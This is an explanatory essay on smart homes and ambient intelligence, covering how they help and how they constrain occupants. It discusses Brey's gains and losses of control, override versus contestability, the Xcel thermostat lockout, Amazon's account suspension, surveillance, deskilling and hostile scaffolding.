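# Smart environments: when help becomes constraint, and how people can override and contest them

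## What is a smart environment, and how does it extend what people can do?

A smart environment is a place with embedded sensors, software and actuators that adapts to the people in it, often without any command. Sensors measure things such as temperature, movement and sound. Actuators, such as valves, motors, switches and locks, change something physical. Homes are the most familiar example, but offices, hospitals, cars, shops and streets can work the same way. The idea has had several names since the late 1980s, chiefly "ubiquitous computing" in the United States and "ambient intelligence" in Europe. *A social and technological view of Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life* (Punie, 2003) treats the two as nearly the same.

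A smart environment can take over chores, save energy and help people who find ordinary switches and screens hard to use. But when it acts for people, it can also do things they don't want, and leaving a home or a street is harder than putting down a phone.

### One turn of the loop

A smart environment works in a loop of four steps: sensing, inferring, acting and learning. An ordinary thermostat only senses and acts, measuring the air temperature and turning on the boiler when the room is colder than the set temperature. It has no information about who is at home or what they like. In *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, a philosophical study of how this technology affects human freedom, Brey (2006) identifies two abilities that go further: context awareness, which is adapting to the situation, and profiling, which is adapting to a particular person's pattern of behaviour.

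In a hypothetical flat on a winter afternoon, the thermometer reads 17 °C and the motion sensor has registered nothing since 8:10 that morning. The software compares these sensor readings with its record of past weekdays and estimates that the tenant will be home at about six. It also estimates from her earlier settings that she likes the living room at 20 °C, and from earlier evenings that the radiators warm the flat by about three degrees an hour. It therefore infers that the heating has to start at five. Any of these inferences could be wrong, because she might be going to the cinema instead of coming home.

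At five, the software opens the heating valve, although nobody has asked for heat. The air warms, the thermometer registers the change, and each later reading partly reflects what the software did a few minutes earlier. Engineers call this closing a feedback loop.

At twenty past six the tenant finds the room stuffy and turns the dial down to 19 °C. The software stores the correction, and after a few such evenings it sets the temperature to 19 °C from the start. Learning is the step that recent AI has changed most. For example, *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) presents a home agent called IoTGPT, which turns ordinary speech into device commands and can learn that one user's "cool" means 22 °C.

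The software learns only from what the tenant does to the controls. If she takes off her jumper instead of turning down the dial, the software receives no correction and keeps the target at 20. Its data are the same whether a tenant is content or could not find the dial.

### From invisible computers to household agents

The computer scientist Mark Weiser coined the term "ubiquitous computing" in 1988 at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, Weiser (1991) argued that the most profound technologies are the ones people stop noticing. He gave the example of electric motors. Around 1900, a single engine drove all of a factory's machines through shafts and pulleys. By the time he wrote, the manual for a typical car listed twenty-two motors and twenty-five solenoids, which drivers used without thinking about them. Weiser expected computers to become just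 as unnoticed, with hundreds in every room.

He also thought this needed very little artificial intelligence. A computer with nothing more than a record of which room it was in could already adapt usefully. In PARC's experimental offices, people wore badges that identified them to receivers around the building. Telephone calls could follow them from room to room, and doors opened only to the right badge wearer. (They stayed shut, of course, for everyone else.)

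The European version was more ambitious about how intelligent the environment would be. Brey credits it to the electronics company Philips, whose research arm proposed "ambient intelligence" in 1999. It combined Weiser's scattered computers with interfaces that would profile their users and respond to speech, gesture and even mood. ISTAG, a group that advised the European Commission on information technology, took up the idea the same year and published scenarios in 2001. Ambient intelligence then became the leading theme of EU research on information technology for 2002 to 2006. Punie puts that programme's budget at €3.6 billion and Brey at €3.7 billion. Punie adds that Microsoft alone spent a similar sum on research every year.

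ISTAG predicted that many applications could reach the market by 2010. Punie was less optimistic, because few consumers had shown much interest in smart homes in more than a decade, and the promoters of household electricity had made very similar promises of a clean, healthy, efficient life a century before. Brey also saw a technical obstacle, since a home would need a form of AI that did not exist in 2006 to be right about people's needs nearly all the time.

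Large language models have removed much of that obstacle. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents in the home, describes a shift in such systems from parsing commands to making decisions based on the state of the household. An agent here is a program that works towards a goal through many steps with little supervision. On 16 September 2026, Google began to let outside agents, including Anthropic's Claude, read and control the devices in a Google Home. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a connected agent can reach every device and its event history, from doorbells and thermostats to light bulbs. It cannot unlock doors. Google's instructions warn that the connection may lead to "unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

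This is still a product for enthusiasts. Early access is limited to US subscribers on a $20-a-month plan, who must create a developer project and configure its credentials to set it up. Everyday use is more modest. In late November 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Google's own home assistant now ran common commands faster and that Google had fixed a bug in stopping media playback.

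### Waiting for a command, or acting first

*Empowering service providers and hardware partners with Gemini for Home* describes Google's aim as a home that "acts proactively on your behalf". Tennenhouse (2000), in *Proactive Computing*, had earlier contrasted proactive systems with "interactive computing", the style that had dominated research for forty years. In interactive computing, a person gives a command, and the machine carries it out and waits for the next one. A proactive system responds to its sensors and acts without waiting for a command.

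David Tennenhouse, then at Intel and previously a research director at the US defence agency DARPA, based his argument for the change partly on the number of processors being made. Manufacturers would make more than eight billion in 2000, but only about 150 million, under two per cent, would go into laptops, desktops and servers. Most would be built into other objects, in contact with the physical world and with no person at a keyboard. Once networked computers outnumber people by a hundred or a thousand to one, nobody can attend to each of them.

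The other part of the argument was that some systems have to respond faster than any human could, as antilock brakes were already doing successfully. In both cases, Tennenhouse concluded that people should move from inside the loop to "above the loop", where they set policy and supervise.

So far this is an argument from necessity. Brey turns it into one about freedom, and reads Tennenhouse as claiming that people gain control by delegating. A person has limited attention. If devices manage the heating, the lights and the shopping list, she can give that attention to things she cares about more, and gain more control over them. Brey calls this a paradox, since people are supposed to gain control by giving it away. This works only if the devices really do anticipate and respond to her needs.

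The argument from numbers is hard to dispute, because nobody wants to approve every movement of every valve in a building. The argument from speed applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. Brakes have to act in a fraction of a second, but a flat takes an hour to warm up, which leaves plenty of time for a question. Weiser had already imagined a device that asks one. In his scenario about a woman named Sal, an alarm clock detects that she is tossing about before waking and quietly asks "coffee?". Sal mumbles "yes", and the coffee is ready when she gets up. The clock starts the exchange, but Sal decides whether coffee gets made. Designers can therefore keep much of the convenience of proactive computing while leaving people in command, at least where the process is slow and the questions are few. With hundreds of devices, answering the questions would itself become a chore.

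Tennenhouse's argument also leaves open who gets to supervise the machines. He writes as though the people who live with a system also set its policy, but in a rented flat the landlord may well set it. Tennenhouse acknowledges that handing decisions to computers raises questions of delegation, safety and accountability, but puts them outside the scope of the article.

### Three gains of control

What, then, does a person actually gain? Brey distinguishes three ways in which a smart environment can confer control.

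A smart environment can let a person reach the same goal with less physical or mental effort. Brey's example is a stereo that starts at a snap of the fingers. In a more recent example, *Amazon baut Alexa+ für Smarthome und Buchungen aus* (2026) describes Amazon's plan for its Alexa+ assistant to pick the washing machine programme after the user says what clothes are in the machine.

These functions are small conveniences for someone who can cross the room and read the dial, but they may determine whether someone who cannot is able to do the task without help. Amazon made this case at the Japanese launch of Alexa+ in October 2026. According to a report of the event, *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), the regional manager Gianmaria Visconti said that most AI products require people to take out a phone, open an app and tap through screens, which does not suit everyone in a household.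 He said an older person could use speech alone to check on taking medicine and get help with booking a medical appointment. This is a company's description of its own product and is not backed by a trial, but it is plausible because a spoken sentence replaces a small screen and a series of taps.

A smart environment can also give people better information about their surroundings, so they can act more successfully. In Weiser's scenario, Sal's car has a mirror that shows the traffic ahead, and she leaves the motorway before she reaches the jam. Constantin lists uses that Google's early testers found for their agents, such as counting the week's loads of laundry and recording how long the lights stayed on. In another, a parent asks what the children did when they got home and receives video clips. The parent is certainly better informed, but a camera is recording the children, who live there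 too.

The last of Brey's gains is that the environment does what people want without any deliberate act on their part. The flat that is warm at six is one example. Another is a scenario Brey quotes, in which a car detects a child seat on the passenger side and switches off the airbag, which could kill an infant. The mother does not have to remember to switch it off herself.

"Control" means something different in this last case. When action becomes easier, the person still decides and begins the action herself. When she has better information, her decision is better informed. When the car switches off the airbag or the flat heats itself, she makes no decision at that moment but gets an outcome she would have chosen. The system has to infer what she would have chosen, and it does this better for some people than for others. *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* (Chandra and Navneet,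 2025), a survey of ethics for household AI, points out that systems trained on the behaviour of neurotypical people understand neurodivergent people poorly and make unhelpful decisions for them. Some of the people with most to gain from a home that needs no instructions may therefore be the ones whose habits it misreads. Brey contrasts the three gains in control with four ways of losing it.

### Who sets the rules, and who can change them

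An occupant is a person who lives in, works in or passes through a smart environment, whether or not they chose it or own it. The tenant in the heated flat is an occupant, and so are a visitor and a pedestrian on a street with sensors. The operator is the person or body that sets the system's rules and can change them, such as a utility, a landlord, an employer, a city or a platform company. In a house whose owner runs all the equipment, one person may be both, but Brey notes that the occupant and operator are often different. In an office, the employer owns the technology, which will tend to serve the organisation's needs before those of its employees.

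Much of an operator's influence comes from setting the default, which is what the system does if nobody acts. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, a guide to connecting AI agents to that home-automation software, describes one such default. The household can choose which sets of tools an agent may use, but all are allowed by default, including one that lets the agent read all logs and history and perform any action. Shared rooms also need defaults because their occupants disagree. If one person likes 18 °C and another 22 °C, Brey observes, a smart heating system has to fall back on a preset value or work out a compromise. Setting it to the average, 20 °C, would give neither person the temperature they asked for.

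People have two different remedies when the result does not suit them. The first is an override, which stops, reverses or replaces what the system is doing now. Turning down the dial at twenty past six was an override, and so is telling a speaker to stop the music. Chandra and Navneet consider delegating decisions acceptable only if people choose when to do so and can always take the decisions back.

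A system is contestable if the people it affects can challenge its actions or rules and obtain a review that can change them. An override changes one action, while a successful challenge can change the rule that produced it. Suppose a landlord's system lowers every flat to 17 °C at eleven at night. A tenant who is up late with a sick child overrides it by pressing a button that warms her flat, but the temperature drops again at eleven the next night. If she objects to the rule, and someone with the power to change it considers her reasons and raises the night setting to 19 °C for every flat, she has successfully contested it.

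A building may have a button for overriding the heating but no complaints procedure, or the reverse. An occupant who has only the button has to press it every night until spring. If she can only complain, she may win her case in March, but she will have been cold since November.

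## How does a helpful environment come to restrict people?

A smart environment can reduce people's control even when nobody wishes them harm. Brey sets four such losses of control against the three gains. The software may be wrong about what a person wants. Even when it is right, going against it can take effort and feel uncomfortable. It may serve somebody other than its user, and it collects information that others can use to control that user. Brey wrote this a year before the first iPhone, and three more such losses are easier to see now: ordinary versions of devices disappear, a house comes to depend on an account with a distant company, and people lose skills they no longer practise.

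### Wrong guesses and the effort of correcting them

If the software heats the flat for six o'clock and the tenant goes to the cinema instead of coming home, she has wasted a little gas. Brey expected such mistakes to be frequent, because people often have trouble working out what they want, cannot predict what they will want in every situation, and change their minds. Some supporters of ambient intelligence argued that a computer with years of data about a person might eventually identify her preferences more accurately than she could. Brey thought this would only create a different problem, because the calculations might be too complex for the system to explain its conclusion to her. If it concluded that she wanted two hundred bottles of Chardonnay, she would have to decide whether to trust that conclusion or her own judgment.

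This dilemma is less serious for a thermostat than Brey suggests. The tenant doesn't need to know how the software arrived at 20 °C, because she can feel whether the room is too warm. The dilemma is more serious when she cannot easily check the software's conclusion, for example when floor sensors indicate that her walking has become unsteady and the software advises her not to use the stairs.

A correct guess can also be a burden. Brey writes that a smart device assigns meanings to behaviour that the person may not have intended, and that she then has to negotiate with the device or correct it to get her own way. Suppose the hall lights and the heating come on whenever a tenant gets up at night. If she only wants a glass of water, she may start creeping along the wall to avoid the motion sensor. Brey expected people to put time and energy into outsmarting their devices. He also expected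 them to feel psychological pressure, since it is uncomfortable to go against a device that is supposed to understand you. He quotes Milon Gupta's 2002 worry that devices nobody notices physically could be "psychologically obtrusive".

Brey offers no experiment to show how strong this pressure is. Financial pressure is easier to document because operators state it in their terms. In demand response schemes, a utility lowers customers' electricity use at peak times, often by adjusting their thermostats. In the terms for one such scheme in British Columbia, Google tells owners of its Nest thermostats that they can override an adjustment by turning the dial, but may lose their reward if they do. In *Smart Thermostat Program Details*, the Center for Energy and Environment warns businesses in Minnesota that the utility may remove customers who opt out too often.

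### When the utility controls the thermostat

The third loss on Brey's list occurs when a device represents the interests of a third party as well as those of its user. His examples are mostly commercial. A bathroom mirror tells a man that he looks tired and recommends a holiday in Hawaii at a special price if he approves within ten minutes. The consultancy Accenture imagined a Barbie doll that checks its wardrobe and orders more clothes from the manufacturer, perhaps without the child knowing. Brey also expected manufacturers to block actions that might expose them to a lawsuit, and insurers to block actions they considered too risky.

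The best-documented case so far involves Xcel Energy, a utility that supplies about 1.5 million customers in Colorado. Around 2016 it started AC Rewards, a voluntary scheme in which customers with certain smart thermostats let the company adjust their air conditioning on the hottest days. Each customer received a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year after that.

An evaluation by the consultancy Guidehouse, included in Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), describes a normal season of the scheme. In the summer of 2020, Xcel adjusted the thermostats on fifteen weekdays, for four or six hours between 2 and 8 p.m. It cooled the homes for two hours beforehand, then raised the temperature setting by 4 °F (about 2 °C). Customers could opt out, and about a fifth of those surveyed after these events said they had.

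Guidehouse found weaknesses in how Xcel informed people. Most new members expected advance notice through the thermostat's app or by email, but the company sent no emails, and few people remembered seeing any notice in the app. Participants usually learned of an event from the thermostat or because the house was getting warmer. Guidehouse suggested email or text alerts, and a temperature limit if the scheme did not already have one. In April 2022, Xcel said it would improve its communications and analyse temperature thresholds that year.

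On 30 August 2022, temperatures in the Denver area were in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32 °C), people were running their air conditioners hard, and a generating unit in Pueblo had failed unexpectedly. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Tony Talarico tried to cool his partner's house in Arvada, but the thermostat displayed a message that the temperature was locked because of an energy emergency. He had seen similar messages before and had been able to override them. This time he could not, and the setting stayed at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C).

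About 22,000 customers were in the same position for hours. On social media, some reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C). A working air conditioner set to 79 °F would normally keep a house well below that, so these homes may have had weak equipment, or the utility may have been limiting how long the compressor ran. The reported temperatures are better evidence than reports of discomfort alone, because in Guidehouse's surveys nearly half the people asked about a day with no event also said their comfort had changed.

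Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, defended the lockout to Denver7, saying that customers had chosen to join in return for the payments and had agreed to give up some control. He said the result was "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" but very helpful to everyone. According to 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time*, Xcel had not locked the thermostats before in the scheme's six years, and was not selling electricity out of state that day. Xcel's website did warn that customers could not override certain rare emergency events.

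Much of this defence is reasonable. If demand exceeds supply, the utility may have to start rolling blackouts, which cut off entire areas, including people who never joined the scheme. One reason to make some events compulsory is that a reserve everybody can withdraw at once is not much use in an emergency. In 2019, South Dakota's regulator asked what would happen if every customer opted out at once. Xcel Energy replied in *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019) that the thermostats there would be registered as a resource with the regional grid operator, which could require an event with no opt-out. O'Connor (2026), in *Electricity Demand Response*, a briefing for Colorado's legislature, notes that a 2005 federal law requires demand response to be quantifiable and reliable.

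The defence is weaker on consent. Talarico did not know that the company could lock him out, and after Guidehouse's findings Xcel had reason to suspect that others didn't either. A week later, Denver7 reported on people who said they had never joined. Thomas Nunley said his thermostat had locked without notice. When he called Xcel, no supervisor was available, and more than a week later nobody had called him back. Lisa Bledsoe had paid $99 for a repair visit because she thought her air conditioner was broken. She was not in AC Rewards, but about ten years earlier she had signed up for an older Xcel scheme that switches air conditioners off and on.

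A lock also prevents a household from acting on information that only it has. Xcel could not tell from a temperature setting whether a resident was healthy or had a heart condition, and the people who did know could not change the setting. Other utilities accept the risk that people will opt out. Seattle City Light's *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ* promises adjustments of only one to three degrees and says the public utility will never override a customer's decision to opt out.

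Romine agreed after the lockout that communication should improve, and said there might be more events if the heat continued. The scheme is still running, and O'Connor reports that Xcel has projected a shortage of generating capacity and plans to use demand response to help cover it. In August 2026, Xcel's enrolment page offered Colorado customers the same $100 and $25, and said they could opt out of "any event, any time". That month, KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) reported that AC Rewards had blocked a Colorado woman from going below 79 °F while the grid was under stress. The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026) describes her video of the on-screen warning. If these reports are right, at least one customer has been locked out since 2022, and the promise on the enrolment page is false.

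A customer could read the thermostat makers' guidance carefully and still not know whether she could change the temperature on the hottest day of the year. Sensi, a thermostat brand, tells customers that an energy provider may make an event mandatory and that they should ask the provider about this. On a page for Xcel customers, Google mentions "critical" events that Xcel may call at any hour, then says that people can stop participating at any time by changing the temperature.

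### Rules that nobody can break

Governments can build their interests into devices too. Brey's example is a car whose door will not open for the driver if she has stopped in a no-parking zone. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had described the general idea in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), where he argued that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, prices, and "architecture", the way a place or program is built. The car door prevents illegal parking without a police officer, whereas a law relies on the threat of a fine afterwards.

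Suppose a driver stops in the no-parking zone because she sees an old man collapse on the pavement. Under an ordinary rule, she can get out and help him. A traffic warden may decide not to write a ticket. If he does, she can appeal, and an official may cancel it or even conclude that the rule needs an exception for emergencies. At each step, somebody looks at the actual case. With the locked door, an engineer settled the matter months earlier without anticipating such an emergency. There is also no ticket to appeal, so the people who wrote the rule may never learn that it had a bad result.

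Another legal scholar, Roger Brownsword, calls this kind of control technological management. In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019) and earlier work, he contrasts rules about what people ought to do with designs that determine what they can do. He worries about losing useful exceptions, but also about losing moral community, in which people should be able to do the right thing because they see that it is right. For example, a driver who cannot park illegally isn't being considerate when she parks elsewhere.

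A strong reply to both arguments is that people have always used walls, fences and speed bumps, and that nobody wants the freedom to set off an airbag in front of an infant. A device that stops a drunk driver from starting a car removes a chance to disobey, but that chance is worth very little compared with a pedestrian's life. The case against unbreakable rules is therefore strongest where good exceptions are common and a breach does little harm, as with parking. Limits on air conditioning in a heatwave are harder to judge, because one household's exception does almost no damage to the grid but twenty thousand might cause a blackout.

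Xcel could have asked its customers to stay at 79 °F and withheld the $25 from those who did not. A family with a sick grandmother could then have turned the dial and either given up the money or disputed the loss later. Because Xcel locked the thermostats instead, the family could only complain afterwards. Brey cites Jürgen Bohn and colleagues, who warned in 2005 that devices with built-in policies could act against their owners' interests, and who wanted a manual override as the minimum safeguard.

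A default is gentler because it leaves every option open. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" for a change in how choices are presented that steers people without forbidding any option or significantly changing their incentives. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, in *Hypernudge* (2017), argued that large amounts of personal data make nudging far more powerful. Unlike a printed form, which presents the same default to everybody, software can choose a default for one person, observe what she does, and keep adjusting it, using data about other people's behaviour as well as her own.

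A building operator who wants cooler flats in winter could set an ordinary default of 18 °C for every flat and post it in the lobby. Tenants can then discuss it and object together. A hypernudge would instead tailor the suggestion to each tenant. The software might find that one tenant accepts 17 °C if the suggestion appears just before she goes to bed, and that her neighbour accepts it after a message about his bill. Both can still refuse, but neither knows what the other was offered, and there may be no posted rule for them to dispute. A tenant with a locked thermostat at least knows that somebody has restricted her, whereas one who has accepted a well-timed suggestion may think the idea was her own.

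Yeung's argument shows how this kind of steering could escape challenge, but not how much it changes what people do. The effect probably varies a great deal, since someone who is shivering, for example, will turn up the heating whatever the app suggests.

### What the sensors record

Surveillance, the last of Brey's four losses, can restrict people even when nothing physically stops them, because they act differently when someone else may see a record of what they do. Brey describes cars that send an insurer details of how their owners drive, so that the insurer can adjust the premium. A driver might then avoid a safe manoeuvre because she suspects the software will count it as reckless.

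Street cameras have had much harsher effects. *Automating Autonomy* (Boro, Lucchini and Lagos, 2025) draws on Azadeh Akbari's 2019 research on Iran, where the authorities use traffic camera footage to enforce compulsory hijab rules against women drivers. Women whose veiling the authorities considered improper faced penalties, including being refused entry to public spaces. The paper also cites a 2020 study by Rathi and Tandon of cameras in India that were installed for women's safety but were also used to police how women dressed and where they went.

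In both countries the equipment had a defensible first purpose, and the restriction came from a later use of the same recordings. People who agree to a sensor can't easily guard against this, because they can only judge the uses they know about. Surveillance also makes it harder to disobey unnoticed. A woman in Tehran can still drive with her hair uncovered, whereas the locked car door would physically stop a driver from breaking a parking rule. But much everyday freedom under bad rules has depended on police missing most of what happens on a street, and a camera at every junction takes away much of that freedom without any change in the law.

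### No ordinary version to go back to

A person who dislikes a smart device can usually avoid all of these problems by using a plain one. The problems become harder to avoid when a manufacturer stops making the plain version, a landlord replaces the keys with an app, or a public service can be used only through a sensor. Brey quotes the computer scientist Marc Langheinrich on a public building that people may enter only if they accept unacceptable data practices. They are free to walk away in theory, but Langheinrich wrote that asking for consent when there is only one option "comes dangerously close to blackmailing".

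Boro and colleagues give the example of smart meters in British homes, which record electricity use in detail and show it to the household. This can help people save. Some energy companies concentrated their trials on low-income communities, and 2018 research by Christine Milchram and colleagues found that families could in some cases be forced to install a £400 meter. Boro and colleagues object that this imposes both a goal, using energy efficiently, and one fixed way of reaching it. They consider it wrong even if the meter eventually pays for itself, because it treats poor people as incapable of making their own decisions. They also think it may backfire, since constant reminders of bills people cannot pay will mainly cause stress.

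The objection is convincing about the display but less so about the meter. The grid is shared, so there are good reasons to measure everyone's use the same way, just as everyone must have a safe fuse box. Those reasons do not explain why the poorest households should go first or pay for the equipment.

People may also be free to leave but have to pay to do so. Under Xcel Energy's 2019 terms for AC Rewards customers in Minnesota, people could have a smart thermostat installed for free, and the company then owned it for two years. A customer who left during that time could have to pay either for the thermostat and its installation or for its removal. The terms also let Xcel change the scheme's rules at any time, so a household that left because it disliked the new rules might still be charged.

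### One account for the whole house

In 2023, Brandon Jackson, a Microsoft engineer in Maryland, lost access to part of his smart home because of a misunderstanding about his doorbell. He mostly controlled his house by speaking to Amazon's Echo devices. On 24 May, an Amazon driver delivered a package, and the next day Jackson found that he was locked out of his Echo Show. According to Fox Business' *Amazon customer claims company locked him out of smart home devices*, customer service directed him to an email from an executive, whom he then called. The executive asked whether he knew why he was locked out, then told him that the driver had reported racist remarks coming from his doorbell.

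Nobody had been at home. Jackson checked his cameras and found that the doorbell, made by another company, had played an automated message: "Excuse me, can I help you?" The driver was walking away with headphones on and seemed to have misheard it. NTD's *Amazon Locked Man Out of Smart Home Devices for a Week* (2023) reports that Jackson promptly sent Amazon the video and that on Friday 26 May, after many calls and emails, he received confirmation that an investigation had begun. Amazon restored the account on Wednesday 31 May, after a holiday weekend. Amazon later said its investigation had found that he "did not act inappropriately".

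Techdirt's *Misunderstanding Locks Amazon User Out Of ‘Smart’ Home Voice Control* (2023) reports that Jackson lost voice control through Alexa, while most of his devices went on working. Many headlines overstated this as Amazon shutting down his smart home. Jackson ran many services on his own equipment at home and had set up other ways of controlling things in case one failed. He explained that he had written his account from the point of view of an ordinary customer who had not done this. Such a customer might have been left with wall switches for some devices and no way to control others.

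Amazon suspended Jackson's account because of a complaint about a delivery, and he lost voice control of his lights because it depended on the same account. Amazon does not seem to have been trying to control his lights, whereas the purpose of the Colorado lockout was to control the air conditioning. Jackson suggested that Amazon could have stopped his deliveries or purchases while it investigated, which would have protected its drivers just as well. He also compared the house to a toaster, which still belongs to its buyer even if he behaves badly.

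Jackson was also penalized before he could argue against it, whereas the driver in the parking case helps the old man first and argues about the penalty later. Jackson's evidence made no practical difference until somebody at Amazon reviewed it. One incident cannot show how common such suspensions are, but a billing dispute, a stolen password or the closure of the company could cut off a house in the same way, even if nobody had accused the customer of anything.

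### Skills people stop practising

Navigation is the most studied example of an everyday skill that people hand over to a machine. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used GPS over their lives, then had them find their way through virtual environments without it. People with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory on average. The heavy users did not report having turned to GPS because of a poor sense of direction, which could otherwise have explained the result. Three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the participants, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory.

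The retest is the most informative part of the study because it follows the same people over time. But it included only thirteen volunteers, too few to estimate precisely how much a given amount of GPS use reduces navigation skill, and the study did not randomly assign them to use GPS or go without it. The result supports a link between relying on GPS and getting worse at navigating unaided, but it is weaker evidence that relying on GPS causes the decline.

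A hospital study gives a clearer effect size. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from the three months before the centres adopted it with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This study was not randomised either, and the patients or the workload may have changed, but a drop of six percentage points among experienced specialists within months is large.

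Neither study took place in a home, and most of what a smart home does takes little skill, such as turning a dial. The findings are more likely to apply to tasks that need regular practice and judgement, such as driving or, for an older person, managing several medicines. Even then, losing the skill may be worth it while the machine works. The loss becomes a constraint when the machine fails, or when its owner wants to stop using it but can no longer do the task herself.

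## Where does help end and constraint begin?

A flat that warms up before its tenant gets home and a thermostat that blocks a customer's commands use much the same sensors, software and valves, so the difference between help and constraint must lie outside the equipment. Philosophers disagree about where. Some look at whether a person can still choose and judge for herself, others at whose interests the arrangement serves. It may also matter who has the power to interfere with her, even if they never use it, or how years of living in such a place change her. These tests often lead to the same conclusion, but they lead to different ones about a thermostat that a utility may lock in an emergency.

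### Blocked options and displaced judgement

Brey describes autonomy as the ability to form one's own goals and values, make one's own decisions and act on them. A smart environment can damage this ability by blocking an option, so that a person cannot do what she has decided to do. It can also displace her judgement, so that nothing stops her from acting but the software has made the decision. (Brey uses the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels, "negative" and "positive" freedom, but swaps them partway through his paper.)

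The political philosopher Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, argues that one person can hinder another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a more burdensome version, or misrepresenting it. If a tenant wants a cooler bedroom on a hot night, her landlord could lock the thermostat, charge her $20 for touching it, or tell her falsely that the dial does not work. A reward she can refuse does not hinder her choice, because it adds an option and leaves the old ones unchanged. On this account, a utility can pay customers to leave their thermostats alone without hindering their choice, since they can still turn the dial and forgo the money. A charge for leaving the scheme would hinder it, because they could otherwise have left for free.

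Blocking an option constrains people even if nobody wants that option. Thomas Hobbes thought that an obstacle makes people unfree only if it stops them doing what they want. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison, and Pettit calls this objection devastating. For the same reason, a tenant who has got used to a locked thermostat is no freer than a neighbour who still resents hers.

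Displaced judgement is harder to pin down. Brey discusses it in reply to advocates of ambient intelligence, who argued that a well-designed environment would only add to people's control. For that to be true, he replies, the environment would have to be right about its users nearly all the time, easy for them to correct, and free from third parties' influence. He argues that people lose control whether the software is "half-witted" or "super smart". Half-witted software will often act against their wishes, while super smart software, as with the two hundred bottles of Chardonnay, makes them choose between its judgement and their own. Brey quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who compared the problem to owning a very clever slave. Keeping the slave ignorant limits its usefulness, Minsky said, but a slave smarter than its owner may make better plans for itself than for him.

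The "super smart" case now looks less remote than it did in 2006. In *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, White, Clark and colleagues (2025) expect smart homes to trace health complaints to causes that neither the occupant nor a human expert would be likely to find. After a year of measurements, for example, a home might conclude that a woman sleeps badly because of her Thursday dinners with an old friend, which she considers the best part of her week.

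Unlike the devices Brey had in mind, an assistant built on a large language model can give reasons in ordinary sentences and answer questions about them. It might list the bad nights, her pulse on each and the time she went to bed. She might then notice that Thursday is also the day she works late, and drink less coffee that afternoon instead of giving up her friend. This weakens the dilemma considerably, because she can check the machine's reasons instead of having to choose between trusting it and trusting herself. But she can check only what she knows something about independently, and a language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the original conclusion.

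Explanations also don't address Brey's concern that a person who relies on a device's judgement may lose freedom even when the device is right, because she defers to another agent. He writes that even an obedient device, if it can tell its user what she wants and should decide, "is still, in a way, our master". If the woman follows the home's advice every time, clear reasons may make it easier for her to keep doing so.

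This argument applies to too many cases. People defer to doctors, maps and knowledgeable friends without thinking they have given up control of their lives. Brey himself accepts that an accurate inference can help someone understand herself better and so make her more autonomous. Deferring seems harmless when a person has chosen whom to trust and on which subjects, and can stop. It is worrying when the adviser stands to gain from the advice or the person cannot get rid of the adviser, but neither condition is about relying on someone else's judgement in itself.

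### Whose interests the environment serves

Philosophers of mind use "scaffolding" for things outside the head that help people think. A jacket hung on the bathroom door reminds its owner to dress smartly in the morning, and a slide rule turns multiplication into lining up two scales. Most writers on the subject have assumed scaffolding is helpful. Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding*, define it more neutrally as "external structure that changes the cognitive demands of a task". They call it benign if it serves the interests of the person attempting the task, and hostile if it undermines those interests and, by doing so, serves somebody else.

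Scaffolding is hostile only if it harms its user and benefits someone else. A badly designed calendar that wastes its owner's time is not hostile, because nobody gains. Timms and Spurrett also require the beneficiary to be "in the loop", meaning they have some influence on where the structure is or how it works. Suppose a man becomes so absorbed in a time-management app that he neglects his work and a competitor overtakes him. The app is bad for him, but it is not hostile if the competitor had no influence over his use of it. It would be hostile if the competitor had recommended it in the hope that this would happen.

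People are vulnerable to this kind of exploitation because they are good at using outside help. Spurrett's *The Extended Cuckoo* compares them to reed warblers, which feed their chicks in response to begging calls. A cuckoo chick calls so fast that it may sound like a whole brood. When researchers in England played recordings of cuckoo calls, reed warblers brought more food regardless of which chicks were in the nest. A warbler that ignored begging calls could not be exploited this way, but its own chicks would starve.

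Timms and Spurrett's main human example is the slot machine, and they draw heavily on the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll. The Liberty Bell of 1899 had three mechanical reels behind a window. On a fair machine of that kind, a patient observer could estimate the odds by watching the reels. In later machines, a random number generator determines the result, and the reels then move to display it. This let designers use a method called virtual reel mapping to separate the odds from what players see.

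Suppose, for example, that each of the three reels has twenty positions, one of them a jackpot symbol. A player would reasonably put the chance of three jackpot symbols at one in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20). But the software draws from sixty numbers for each reel and assigns only one to the jackpot, so the true chance is one in 216,000. If the designer assigns ten numbers to each of the positions just above and just below the jackpot, that symbol will stop one place from the winning line on a third of spins, compared with a tenth on a reel whose positions were equally likely. The player therefore sees frequent near misses, which several studies have found encourage people to keep playing, although some researchers dispute the effect. The purpose stated in the 1984 patent for the method was a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff" than it really had.

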